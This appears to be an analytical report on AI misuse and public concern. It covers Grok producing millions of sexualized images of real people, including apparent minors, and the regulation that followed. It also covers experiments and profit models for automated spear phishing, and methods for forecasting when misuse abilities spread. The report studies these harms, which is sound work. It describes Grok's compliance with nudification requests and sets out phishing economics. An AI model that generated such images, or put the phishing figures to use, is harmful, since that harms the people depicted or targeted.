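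The best-known estimate of the scale came later that month from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. Using an AI-assisted analysis, it classified 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualized, which implies about 3 million in total. It also found 101 sexualized images of apparent children, which implies about 23,000. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results.

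The sample is large enough that the main figure has a 95 percent margin of error of only about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images. The figure for children is less certain because it rests on only 101 images, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition of "sexualized" matters far more. The Center included anyone in underwear or swimwear, whether or not the person was real or had consented, so a holiday picture of a willing adult would count. Conger and colleagues made a separate, more conservative estimate for the nine days from 31 December, counting only images of women, and arrived at 1.8 million, or 41 percent of the images posted. Neither figure is the number of victims, because one person may appear in many images.

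Conger and colleagues note that MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums of its kind, hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023. Even by the lower estimate, Grok's users produced more images than that within days. The comparison exaggerates the difference in effort, because making a video takes more work than editing a photograph.

### Other explanations for the outcry

Elon Musk, who controls X and the company that makes Grok, promoted the tool while the misuse was spreading. On 31 December he shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and Conger and colleagues report that interest surged that day. They found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then on, about fourteen times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before.

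The feature was already live for the last two of the earlier nine days, so its effect can be roughly separated from that of Musk's post. The Center's total of 4.6 million images starts on 29 December, and Conger and colleagues' total of 4.4 million starts on 31 December. If the two totals are comparable, Grok posted about 200,000 images on 29 and 30 December, or 100,000 a day. The average would then be about 16,000 a day in the week before the feature and nearly 500,000 a day after Musk's post. Use would have risen about sixfold with the feature and another fivefold after the post. This calculation is fragile because it depends on a small difference between two large, rounded numbers. The second rise might also have happened without Musk, as more users saw what others had made.

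Public visibility is harder to separate from access. A person whose photograph went through a nudification app might never find out, but a target on X could find the altered picture under her own post. Bouchaud found that 97.5 percent of replies mentioning Grok were to someone else's post. Journalists and researchers could also see and count the images. Concern might therefore have risen even if the worldwide number of forged sexual images had stayed the same.

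However, publishing the image was one of the original four steps, so some of this visibility resulted from easier access. An evaluation that measured only how hard the image was to make would have missed that publishing it had become easier. Grok's separate app and website, which people could use in private, offer a useful comparison. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the app and website could still depict full nudity and sexual acts after X had restricted the public account. If ease of production were enough to cause alarm, the app should have attracted at least as much attention as the bikini pictures. Daily counts of articles about each would test this.

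Children were among the victims, which probably made officials act faster. Sexual images of children are illegal in most countries, and regulators don't have to argue about whether they cause harm. Bouchaud identified 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing, some of them very young, and Ofcom cited possible child abuse material when it opened its investigation. But people had been using AI to make such material for years, so the presence of children doesn't explain why the outcry came in January 2026.

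Regulators also had a single, well-known company to investigate. X had legal duties under online safety laws that Britain and the European Union had passed before the feature appeared, whereas a nudification website may have an anonymous owner in another country.

Access still matters under all of these explanations. The feature came before the promotion, the surge and the complaints, and without it Musk would have had little to promote and regulators little to investigate. But the case also counts against a simple version of the claim that concern rises when a misuse becomes accessible to ordinary users. Nudification had probably reached that point at least two years earlier, and concern had already produced new laws in England. Grok caused another jump in concern well after that, by removing steps that a test of image-making alone would not have measured.

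### Investigations and bans

Several countries banned Grok, according to SpaceDaily, and Conger and colleagues report investigations in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States. Governments took most of these actions before anyone published the estimate of 3 million images, so they were reacting to visible examples rather than a measured rate of abuse. Their speed fits Slovic's idea of signal value, because each example showed that any user could do the same to any photograph.

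The investigations moved more slowly. Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom decided in February that xAI, the company behind Grok, was outside its jurisdiction for this case. In October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to the platform's duties on illegal content, complaints and reporting, and the case remained open.

The European Commission opened its own investigation in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that X had published three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's service or closely enough related to it. One of the reports rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. A platform that listed the steps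 its new feature removed for misusers would have had reason to reconsider that rating before release.

In May 2026, EU legislators also agreed to ban AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes, after what Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) calls global outrage over Grok. They added the ban to a package of AI Act amendments already under negotiation. As with the Online Safety Bill in England, a suitable bill was available when concern rose.

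The EU ban on nudification apps also covers AI systems that were not designed for that purpose. Companies may not sell a system in the EU without reasonable safety measures to prevent nudified images (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). How easily a system can be misused is therefore a legal question even if its developer did not intend the misuse. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies that break it risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

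A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but a user who can still open the website faces the same steps as before, and a ban changes access only if it makes one of those steps harder. An evaluator could repeat the timed test with the same reference user every few months to see whether enforcement has had any effect.

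### Why 3 percent is not a fall from 65 percent

Fontana and colleagues later estimated how often people still used Grok's public account for sexual forgeries. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they collected about 2 million conversations by checking Grok's replies at random times. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and 50,041 still had images the researchers could analyse. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations as sexual requests that Grok had fulfilled, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture. The confirmed cases make up 3.05 percent of the conversations with analysable images, or 2.94 percent if those 57 are excluded.

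This figure and the Center's 65 percent measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show a fall of about 95 percent in three months. The Center counted images, including any that showed someone in revealing clothes, whatever the user had asked for. Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which a user explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and received a picture that fulfilled the request. A request for an ordinary beach scene with people in swimwear could have added to the Center's total but should not have added to theirs.

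The later study also took place entirely after X's restrictions, and Fontana and colleagues have no earlier sample made with the same method. They say they can't tell whether the rate rose, fell or stayed the same. Their sample excludes private use of the app and conversations whose images had disappeared, some of which may have been among the worst.

The best evidence of a fall comes from AI Forensics, the organization that published Bouchaud's study, because it compared a similar measure at two dates. About half of the images in its sample from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January, the share was below 10 percent. X had limited the feature to paying users a few days before, and its broader restrictions were only just coming into force. This suggests that a modest barrier had a large effect, although X may have made other, unannounced changes. A subscription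 costs money and may make a user easier to identify, either of which could discourage someone acting on a whim. Some users may instead have moved to Grok's app, where they could still use the feature as before.

Even a low rate can mean many victims on a large platform. The 3 percent refers only to conversations that produced an image, which were about 2.5 percent of conversations in the sample. Comparing two periods requires both the total number of images and the share that are sexual, because a fall in either would reduce the harm.

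### Do easy tools create intent?

Easier tools might make more people want to commit a misuse, as well as helping those who already want to. Someone who would never have searched for a nudification website may see other users altering a stranger's photograph and join in. If this is common, a forecast based on the number of people who already want to commit the misuse will be too low.

Requests on the 4chan board are unusually direct evidence that people can want to misuse AI without having the means. Cui and colleagues could match only 22.6 percent of the requests to an image made in response. In about 13,000 cases, someone apparently wanted a sexual image of a real person and did not get one there. The true number is lower, because the face-matching software will have missed some responses and people may have repeated their requests. Still, thousands of posts asked for an image that the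 poster had not been able, or had not bothered, to make. Some posters could presumably have used an app for a few cents. They may have wanted a free image, a better one or an audience, so even a cheap app had not removed every barrier for them.

The same study contains evidence that supply increases demand. Cui and colleagues identified 61 regular producers who posted under consistent names and made about a fifth of all the images and videos. Members of this group started the five threads with the most requests, and requests peaked when the most prolific of them opened new threads. Some offered a menu of sexual scenes, some accepted only private individuals as targets, and a few wanted to know the target's name and relationship to the requester. Cui and colleagues conclude that these producers prompt requests and influence who becomes a target.

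But the timing may have a simpler explanation, which is that people who already wanted an image waited until someone was there to make it. The menus and rules are stronger evidence that the producers influenced requests, because they could lead someone to ask for a scene or a target they had not originally had in mind. Even so, everyone on that board had gone looking for sexual images, so the producers may have redirected an existing wish more often than they created one.

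Grok reached people who had not gone looking for a way to make sexual images. In several of the cases Bouchaud examined, teenagers had posted pictures of themselves with a harmless request, such as to appear as a ballerina, and men then asked Grok in the comments for sexual versions. Some of these men probably would not otherwise have saved the photograph, found an app and paid for the result. But they may already have wanted such images, just not enough to act until it took only a few seconds.

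In the earlier example of 100,000 would-be forgers, about 75,000 would already act if a forgery took four hours. Cutting the time to a few seconds could add at most 25,000 more, an increase of a third. Grok's output rose fourteenfold, even though apps already took only minutes. If the population of would-be forgers was fixed, most of them must have been unwilling to spend even those few minutes, or had not known about or trusted the apps. Otherwise, the feature, or seeing others use it, created new intent. The output figures count images of all kinds, not perpetrators, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

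Fontana and colleagues' data suggest that determined and casual users both matter. The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users, about 4 percent of everyone who requested an image. Of these users, 170 made more than one request and accounted for 56 percent of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for 20 percent. The rest appear only once. Some of them probably acted on impulse, but the researchers saw only a sample of each person's activity, so some may have made more requests than were recorded.

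Comparing countries that banned Grok with similar countries that did not could provide a better test. If traffic to other nudification websites rose only where Grok was banned, users already wanted to make these images and went elsewhere to do it. If that traffic stayed the same in the countries with a ban while use of Grok fell, much of the misuse probably depended on how easy and visible Grok had made it. Committed users seem to persist. Fontana and colleagues cite a study of three forums for making such images, which found that a new American law had not suppressed their activity.

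Forecasters should not treat intent as fixed. Current requests and visits to existing tools give a low estimate of how many people will commit the misuse once it becomes easier. A high estimate has to include people who have never looked for a tool but might use one that appears in front of them, especially if they can see others doing so. The two estimates will differ most when a developer plans to add a capability to a service that millions of people already use.

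## Calculating when a misuse starts to pay

A fraudster's willingness to act is easier to estimate than a would-be forger's because it depends mostly on money. Someone who can earn more in an ordinary job than by sending scam emails has little financial reason to send them. The break-even threshold is therefore most useful when defined as the point at which an hour of the misuse earns more than an hour of other work. Spear phishing suits this calculation because AI mainly changed how long it takes to write a convincing personal email.

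### An experiment with 101 volunteers

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested automated phishing on 101 people recruited through flyers and mailing lists at universities. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work, and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups, sent each person a phishing email and recorded who clicked the link. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

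| Type of email | Recipients who clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scam, adapted from real spam | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Fully automated | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| Automated, with human edits | 14 of 25 | 56% |

For the automated emails, one language model searched the web and wrote a profile of each volunteer, and another wrote an email based on the profile. The profiles were accurate and useful for 88 percent of people and described the wrong person for 4 percent. The researchers also did the same work by hand for four people, which took about 34 minutes per person.

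The groups were small, so the true click rate for automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 71 percent. The gap between the experts and the automated system could be as large as 28 points in either direction. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the two are equally good, though it is much stronger evidence that both did better than the ordinary scam.

### The profit model

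Heiding and colleagues estimate the revenue from one email by multiplying the chance that the recipient clicks, the chance that a click leads to a payment, and the size of the payment. They subtract the cost of sending the email, convert the result to an hourly figure, and deduct the wage the sender could have earned elsewhere:

profit per hour = (*m* × *p* × *q* − *C*) / *t* − *w*

Here *m* is the payment, *p* the click rate, *q* the share of clicks that lead to a payment, *C* the cost of sending one email, *t* the hours a person spends on it, and *w* the hourly wage.

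They set *m* at $136 and *q* at 2.35 percent. An expert's email then brings in 0.542 × 0.0235 × $136, or about $1.73 on average. Sending it costs one cent and writing it takes half an hour, so the expert earns about $3.44 an hour. The average American wage was $34.55, so the expert would earn about $31 an hour more in an ordinary job.

An automated email brings in almost the same amount, $1.72, and costs five cents, four of them for the AI models. The researchers assume it takes only one minute of human time, so the sender earns about $100 an hour, $66 more than the American wage. The whole advantage comes from the time saved. Having a person edit the automated emails raised the click rate by two percentage points but cut hourly earnings by more than half.

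This calculation leaves out the cost of building the system. Heiding and colleagues estimate that it would take 260 hours at $62 an hour, or $16,120. The number of emails needed to recover that cost is

*N* = $16,120 / (*m* × *p* × *q* − *C* − *w* × *t*)

They use the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, or about nine cents a minute. Each email then makes a profit of about $1.58, and the sender breaks even with a group of 10,213 people. That number falls to 2,859 if 7.9 percent of clicks lead to a payment and rises to 54,123 if only 0.6 percent do. At the American wage, the sender needs about 14,700 people instead of 10,213, and never breaks even at the 0.6 percent rate because each email loses 19 cents.

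### Which assumptions matter most

Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click on a phishing link makes money, so they took their three payment rates from lawful marketing, using the rates at which clicks become sales. The middle rate is the median across industries, the highest is for food and drink, and the lowest is for property. The break-even size differs nearly twentyfold between the highest and lowest rates, so this unknown rate matters more than any result of the experiment.

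The payment is almost as uncertain. The $136 matches the average loss per phishing complaint to the FBI in 2021, as reported by Comparitech, a consumer technology website. The average calculated from the FBI's later figures is $63 for 2023, $362 for 2024 and $1,127 for 2025. The automated sender would earn about $45 an hour if the payment were $63 and about $850 an hour if it were $1,127. At the 2025 figure, even the human expert would earn $29 an hour, well above the Russian wage. A rise in victims' losses can therefore make a misuse profitable without any change in technology.

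An average loss per complaint is also a poor estimate of what a typical theft brings in. Some people report a phishing email that cost them nothing. Cryptocurrency was involved in 4 percent of phishing complaints in 2025 but just over half of the losses, so a few large thefts strongly affect the average.

The model also omits the work of turning a click into money, and Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes their profit estimates too high. About one automated email in 79 leads to a payment. If each payment took an hour of extra work, the automated sender's earnings would fall from $100 to about $57 an hour.

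The most doubtful assumption is how long older methods take. In the model, each email takes the expert half an hour, but in the experiment the experts wrote one message about a research project and sent it to everyone in their group, changing only the name. Half an hour spread over 25 people is 72 seconds each, and at that rate the expert would earn about $86 an hour. Heiding and colleagues rightly point out that a single message would not suit a larger, more varied audience, but their comparison still overstates how much AI saved in a group of this size.

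The ordinary scam has the same problem. At 15 minutes per email, it never makes a profit in the model, even at Russian wages. Yet criminals have sent such emails for decades, and they can do so profitably because bulk email takes almost no time per recipient. To estimate when AI makes phishing more profitable, an evaluator has to compare AI phishing with bulk email as criminals actually use it.

### A larger experiment with lower click rates

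*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) tested phishing emails on about 7,700 employees of a German university as part of its existing phishing training. The researchers searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information about 4,010 of them. Language models running on the researchers' own computer used this information to write personalized emails to 3,310 people, for about $0.03 each.

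About 10.0 percent of these people clicked, compared with 3.9 percent of those who received a generic email. Click rates were similar whether a person or a model had written the generic text. A security researcher also wrote individual emails to 100 people, spending seven minutes on each, and 24.2 percent of those who received one clicked.

Among comparable people, automatic personalization raised the click rate by a factor of less than two. The overall click rate for personalized emails was more than two and a half times the rate for generic ones, but the two groups of recipients differed. Only people with public information about them could receive a personalized email, while most of the generic emails went to people without any. When the researchers sent generic emails to 600 people with public information, about 6 percent clicked on average, with subgroups ranging from 3.3 to 7.6 percent.

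About 12 percent of people with a little or a moderate amount of public information about them clicked on a personalized email, but only about half that share of people with the most did. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased long profiles more heavily and lost the specific details. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, suggest another reason. They showed 180 American workers phishing emails with four levels of detail about their jobs. The odds that someone said they would click rose 28 percent with each extra level, but details that were wrong, vague or unusual for that workplace made people suspicious. These participants knew the emails were fake, so their answers are weaker evidence than clicks.

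### The profit model at a 10 percent click rate

If the click rate for automated emails is 10.0 percent and nothing else in the profit model changes, each email brings in 0.10 × 0.0235 × $136, or about 32 cents. After the five-cent cost, the sender earns 27 cents a minute, or $16.18 an hour. This is about three times the Russian wage but less than half the American one, so the misuse has crossed the break-even threshold in Russia but not in the United States.

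| Email | Click rate | Time per email | Earnings per hour before the wage | Above $5.47 (Russia)? | Above $34.55 (US)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scam (Heiding and colleagues) | 11.5% | 15 minutes | $1.43 | No | No |
| Human expert (Heiding and colleagues) | 54.2% | 30 minutes | $3.44 | No | No |
| Automated (Heiding and colleagues) | 53.8% | 1 minute | $100.17 | Yes | Yes |
| Automated (Czybik and colleagues) | 10.0% | 1 minute | $16.18 | Yes | No |
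| Human writer (Czybik and colleagues) | 24.2% | 7 minutes | $6.54 | Yes | No |

At the lower click rate, recovering the $16,120 takes about 90,000 emails at the Russian wage instead of 10,213. Sending that many would mean emailing every employee with public information at more than twenty universities of this size. If only 0.6 percent of clicks lead to a payment, the automated sender earns $1.90 an hour, which is less than an ordinary job pays even in Russia.

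The result now depends most on the assumption that each email takes a minute of human time. Czybik and colleagues' system needed no human work on individual emails, apart from the checks they made for ethical reasons. If a fraudster spent ten seconds on each email instead of a minute, earnings would rise to about $97 an hour, and the business would pay in either country. As automation removes the remaining labour, whether the business pays depends less on wages and more on the price of computing.

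But personalized emails also have to earn more than generic ones to be worth the extra expense. Raising the click rate from 6 to 10 percent is worth 0.04 × 0.0235 × $136, or about 13 cents per recipient. The models cost about four cents and a minute of Russian labour costs about nine cents, so together they use up the whole gain. Personalization would pay only for a fraudster who had automated nearly all the work or who expected to steal much more than $136 at a time.

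### Why the studies disagree about human writers

Heiding and colleagues found that automated emails did as well as those written by human experts, but in Czybik and colleagues' experiment the human writer was more than twice as effective. Chance may explain part of the disagreement. The first study had only about 25 people in each group. The second had thousands in its automated group, but only 99 of the human writer's emails were delivered, so the human click rate could be anywhere from about 17 to 34 percent. But even 17 percent is well above the automated emails' rate of about 10 percent, so the human writer's advantage in the second study is probably real.

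Differences in how the messages were written probably explain much more. Heiding and colleagues' AI system wrote a personal email to each recipient from a detailed profile, while their experts wrote one good template for a whole group. In Czybik and colleagues' study, the models and the human writer all worked from the same public information and wrote to each recipient individually.

The studies also used different models. Heiding and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among the best models available in 2024. Czybik and colleagues used smaller open-weight models because they assumed that an attacker would want to avoid a company's servers, and because the university required privacy. In a small trial with consenting people, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the local models. Progress between model generations may also matter. Czybik and colleagues describe an earlier experiment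 by Heiding and colleagues, from 2023, in which GPT-4's emails had click rates of up to 44 percent and human-written emails up to 79 percent. Neither newer study tested the models of late 2026, so the human advantage may already have disappeared.

Click rates were much lower in the second study mainly because its participants were recruited differently. The volunteers in the first study had signed up to receive emails and had told the researchers what they worked on. The German employees had been warned a week earlier that phishing tests were coming, and had done similar training before. A real victim hasn't asked for the email or been warned recently, so the true click rate for these emails could be between the two results.

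### Figures that came from the laboratory

Much of what the press has reported about real-world AI phishing seems to come from the smaller experiment. A Microsoft summary of cyber threats in 2025 gives a 54 percent click rate for automated phishing, 4.5 times the usual rate. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* repeats this, along with a 12 percent rate for ordinary attempts and a possible fiftyfold rise in profits. These figures all match Heiding and colleagues' results, so they probably come from 52 volunteers and a profit model rather than from Microsoft's customers. The academic review *SoK* (2025) likewise attributes the 54 and 12 percent rates to phishing operations. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), the journal version of the experiment, still reports results from the same 101 people.

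An evaluator who counted these reports as separate evidence would be far too confident. To find out whether phishing has crossed the threshold in practice, we need data on the emails criminals send.

Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks used software to look for AI-written text in malicious emails that Barracuda had caught. They calibrated the software on emails sent before ChatGPT existed. They estimated that AI wrote at least 51 percent of the spam in April 2025 and about 14 percent of the emails in business email compromise, a fraud in which someone poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. Their lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly used AI to remove errors and had not changed their strategies.

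*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also found little sign of the detailed personalization that the profit model assumes. It used language models to score 6,000 reported phishing emails and a set of AI-generated ones based on social media posts. The reported emails that the models classed as spear phishing scored 8.6 percent for personalization, compared with 75 to 92 percent for the generated ones. Convincing personal emails may be missing from the sample because nobody recognized and reported them. But the gap is so large that most criminals had probably not adopted the method.

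### Why phishing caused less alarm

AI-written email seems to have alarmed the public less than cloned voices or forged images, although the evidence is indirect. Legislators have passed many laws on deepfakes and nudification, but *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers behind the 51 percent estimate, saw no reason to worry as long as the spam remained text. Monthly counts of news articles about AI phishing and deepfakes would be a better test.

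One possible reason is that victims can't tell that AI was used. Of the 191,561 phishing complaints the FBI received in 2025, only 803 (0.4 percent) mentioned AI. For business email compromise, the share was 0.5 percent, far below the 14 percent of such emails that AI may have written. The two figures cover different sets of attacks, but the gap suggests that most victims don't know when AI wrote the email. Someone who pays after hearing a daughter's voice will wonder where the voice came from once they learn she never called, whereas a well-written email gives victims little reason to suspect AI because a person could have written it.

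This explains why few victims complain about AI, but not why experts and legislators, who can read the research, are less concerned too. They may regard the crime as familiar. Phishing made up nearly a fifth of all complaints to the FBI in 2025, more than any other type, so another case is little sign of a new danger. But familiarity with the crime can't be enough, because grandparent scams were also familiar and voice cloning still made them alarming. People may also need to be familiar with the means, since a copied voice suggests that criminals have a new ability in a way that a fluent email doesn't. Researchers could test this by describing the same theft to different people and varying only whether the thief used an email or a voice, and whether AI produced it.

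Another explanation is that filters stop the emails before anyone sees them. Filters clearly stop many ordinary scams, and Heiding and colleagues had to tone down their emails before common email programs would accept them. But when Czybik and colleagues ran their emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged only 1 of 3,949. The university had exempted the experiment from filtering, so the filter's weakness didn't affect the click rates.

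Better filters might change that. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge 381 emails, and it detected 97 percent of the phishing without flagging a legitimate message. But only 18 of the emails were legitimate, so the result doesn't rule out a false alarm rate as high as 15 percent, which would be too high for any office.

There are signs that criminals are moving to channels with weaker filters, as might be expected if filters were blocking the threat. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), from an industry association that collects reports of phishing, includes one member's finding that voice phishing rose by 20 percent and text-message phishing by 40 percent in a single quarter. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports a 40 percent rise in the success of deception on mobile phones.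 But criminals would also move to phones if scams there made more money, and neither report shows that filters caused the shift.

The simplest explanation is that there has been no large, visible increase in phishing to cause alarm. APWG counted 1,350,037 phishing attacks in the last quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and 1,069,681 in the second quarter of 2026, about a fifth fewer. It counts fake websites rather than emails or victims, and some email systems now stop people from forwarding suspicious messages to it, so the count could miss a rise in well-targeted attacks. June 2026 was the busiest month since April 2023, but a single month isn't enough to show a trend. Frauds asking businesses for wire transfers rose by 88 percent in the same quarter, and APWG attributes much of the increase to one gang that sends fake invoices for executive coaching.

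Losses are the main evidence on the other side. Between 2023 and 2025, phishing complaints to the FBI fell by 36 percent, but the reported losses rose from $18.7 million to $215.8 million. Better targeting would produce this pattern, but so would a few large cryptocurrency thefts. The people who complain have also changed. Phishing complaints from those aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064, though losses among younger people also increased about ninefold. Complaints that mention AI account for less than 5 percent of the 2025 losses, but this is weak evidence against a role for AI because so few victims could detect it.

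Invisible AI and slow adoption together fit these data better than filters or familiarity do. Criminals widely use language models to polish their text, which victims don't notice, but they seem to make little use of the detailed personalization that would change who gets targeted. One possible reason, based on the profit model, is that personalized emails may earn little more than generic ones until almost all the work is automated.

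Phishing is therefore a weak counterexample to the claim that public concern follows once a misuse starts to pay. The threshold that researchers calculated for 2024 depends on a payment rate taken from another source and an unrealistic version of the older method, and most criminals have not behaved as if they had crossed it. Phishing would become a strong counterexample if personalized emails became common in real campaigns and losses kept rising, but concern stayed low. Researchers could check for this by scoring a random sample of reported emails for personalization every quarter and tracking losses and news coverage over the same period.

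## Forecasting the date of a crossing

The break-even calculation for phishing used one year's models and prices. A forecast has to estimate when models that don't exist yet will cross a threshold. It can be built in five steps:

1. Give the same test to each new generation of models.
2. Fit a trend to the scores and find the date when it reaches the threshold.
3. Add the time open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed models, which developers keep on their own servers.
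4. Add the time it takes someone to turn the ability into a product that beginners can use.
5. State the probability that all this will have happened by a particular date.

### Fitting the trend

If the test changes, a higher score may only mean that the questions got easier. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, mentions that OpenAI rewrote a multiple-choice biology benchmark as open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. The new version may well be better, but forecasters can't use its scores to extend a trend that began with the old one.

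Models also eventually answer nearly everything on a fixed test correctly, so the test stops measuring their progress. The research firm SemiAnalysis responded by setting the best result in each era to 100. Its scores show how far each model trailed the leader of its time, but not how much the leaders improved from one era to the next. A forecaster should therefore start with a test that current models mostly fail and, when replacing it, run both tests on the same models to link the two series of scores.

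Success rates can't follow a straight line for long, because it would soon pass 100 percent. The usual remedy is to convert each rate *s* into log-odds, ln[*s*/(1 − *s*)], which have no upper limit. They are 0 at 50 percent, about 1.4 at 80 percent and about 2.9 at 95 percent. If the log-odds start at *a* and rise by *b* each month, the trend reaches a threshold rate *T* after

*t* = (ln[*T*/(1 − *T*)] − *a*) / *b* months.

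### A projection from two points

The 2024 phishing experiment with 101 volunteers shows how forecasting can go wrong. In an appendix, Heiding and colleagues used "a simple linear projection" to estimate how well AI phishing would perform in 2025. AI models had done far worse than human experts in their 2023 study and matched them in 2024, so the researchers expected models to outperform the experts soon.

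A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the fit gives no estimate of the projection's error. The two experiments also differed in more than the AI model. The highest click rate for AI emails rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 54 percent in 2024, while the rate for human experts fell from 79 to 54 percent. The gap closed mostly because the human rate fell, and experts presumably did not become worse at phishing within a year.

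The projection would also have failed for another of the study's measures. The researchers judged that 25 percent of AI emails needed no changes in 2023 and 71 percent in 2024. A straight line gives 117 percent for 2025, while the same calculation in log-odds gives 95 percent.

It is still unclear whether the projection came true. In the later experiment at a German university, individually written human emails did much better than automated ones, which counts against the projection. But that experiment used smaller open-weight models, and the projection was about the best models. A checkable forecast would name the models, the recipients and the margin. For example, it might give a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2025, in a randomized test on 2,000 employees, emails from the best hosted model would have a click rate at least five percentage points higher than individually written human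 emails.

### How long open-weight models take to catch up

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag in days, from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Several major releases were two to six months behind, including Llama 3.1 405B (71 days), Kimi K3 (95), DeepSeek-R1 (130) and Amazon Ergo (175). The current leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared.

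Open-weight models fall a day further behind every day between releases, so the gap on release day is too short to use in most forecasts. If they were always 64 days behind at release and a new one came out every 90 days, the average gap would be 109 days.

Most other estimates are a little longer. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its index of many benchmarks, up from three months in its earlier estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can complete, measured in human working time. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could, and the length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so the delay is 5.5 × log₂(1.74) months.

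The delay also depends on the ability. For cyberattack skills, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) estimates four to seven months as of July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The choice of test can matter even more. *How far behind are open models?* found a delay of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Estimates for Llama 3.1 405B differ even more. Raschka's index puts it 71 days behind in July 2024, but by SemiAnalysis's measure, open models had only then caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was more than a year old. For a misuse that no benchmark covers, it is reasonable to assume a delay of about four months,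 with a range of two to ten.

Forecasts that extrapolate the gap between open and closed models depend on the trend continuing. Mozilla found that the task length open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap has recently grown. Dborin predicted an exact day in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. Amazon had released Ergo's weights two days earlier, but Ergo was about six months behind the best closed model, and the best open-weight model was three months behind. The prediction therefore failed if "frontier" means level with the best closed model.

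Some misuse can happen before the ability is available in open-weight models, as the Grok case showed. A forecast should therefore include an earlier date in case a developer releases the ability with weak safeguards.

### From a model to a simple product

The delay before someone turns an ability into a simple product is harder to estimate, because few people record when the first easy version appears. For sexual images, DreamBooth came out a month after Stable Diffusion, and 12 months later undressing services had more than 24 million visitors. Mass use therefore came at most 13 months after the open weights were released. Some of these services already existed, though, and could have switched to the new models almost immediately.

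The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed, first saw AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in early 2024. These were existing pornographic videos with a child's face added. Less than two years later, according to 2025 data in IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, numerous websites needed only one photograph to make a video. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) adds that single applications now do what once took several separate tools, and that they require no technical expertise.

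Packaging should be faster when the distribution network already exists. Kamachee and colleagues cite Civitai's report that its users trained 446,000 add-on files in 2024, and they found ready-made instructions on the site for producing custom sexual videos in minutes. An evaluator could record how long each new open-weight model takes to appear in such instructions, and then in a paid app. These times would be better evidence for the next forecast than one episode from 2022.

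### Falling prices

To estimate when a misuse will become profitable, a forecaster needs the cost of the same task at several dates. If the cost halves every *h* months, it falls from *c* to a break-even cost *k* after *h* × log₂(*c*/*k*) months. For example, if the cost halves every six months, a task that costs $1 today would reach a break-even cost of 20 cents in about 14 months.

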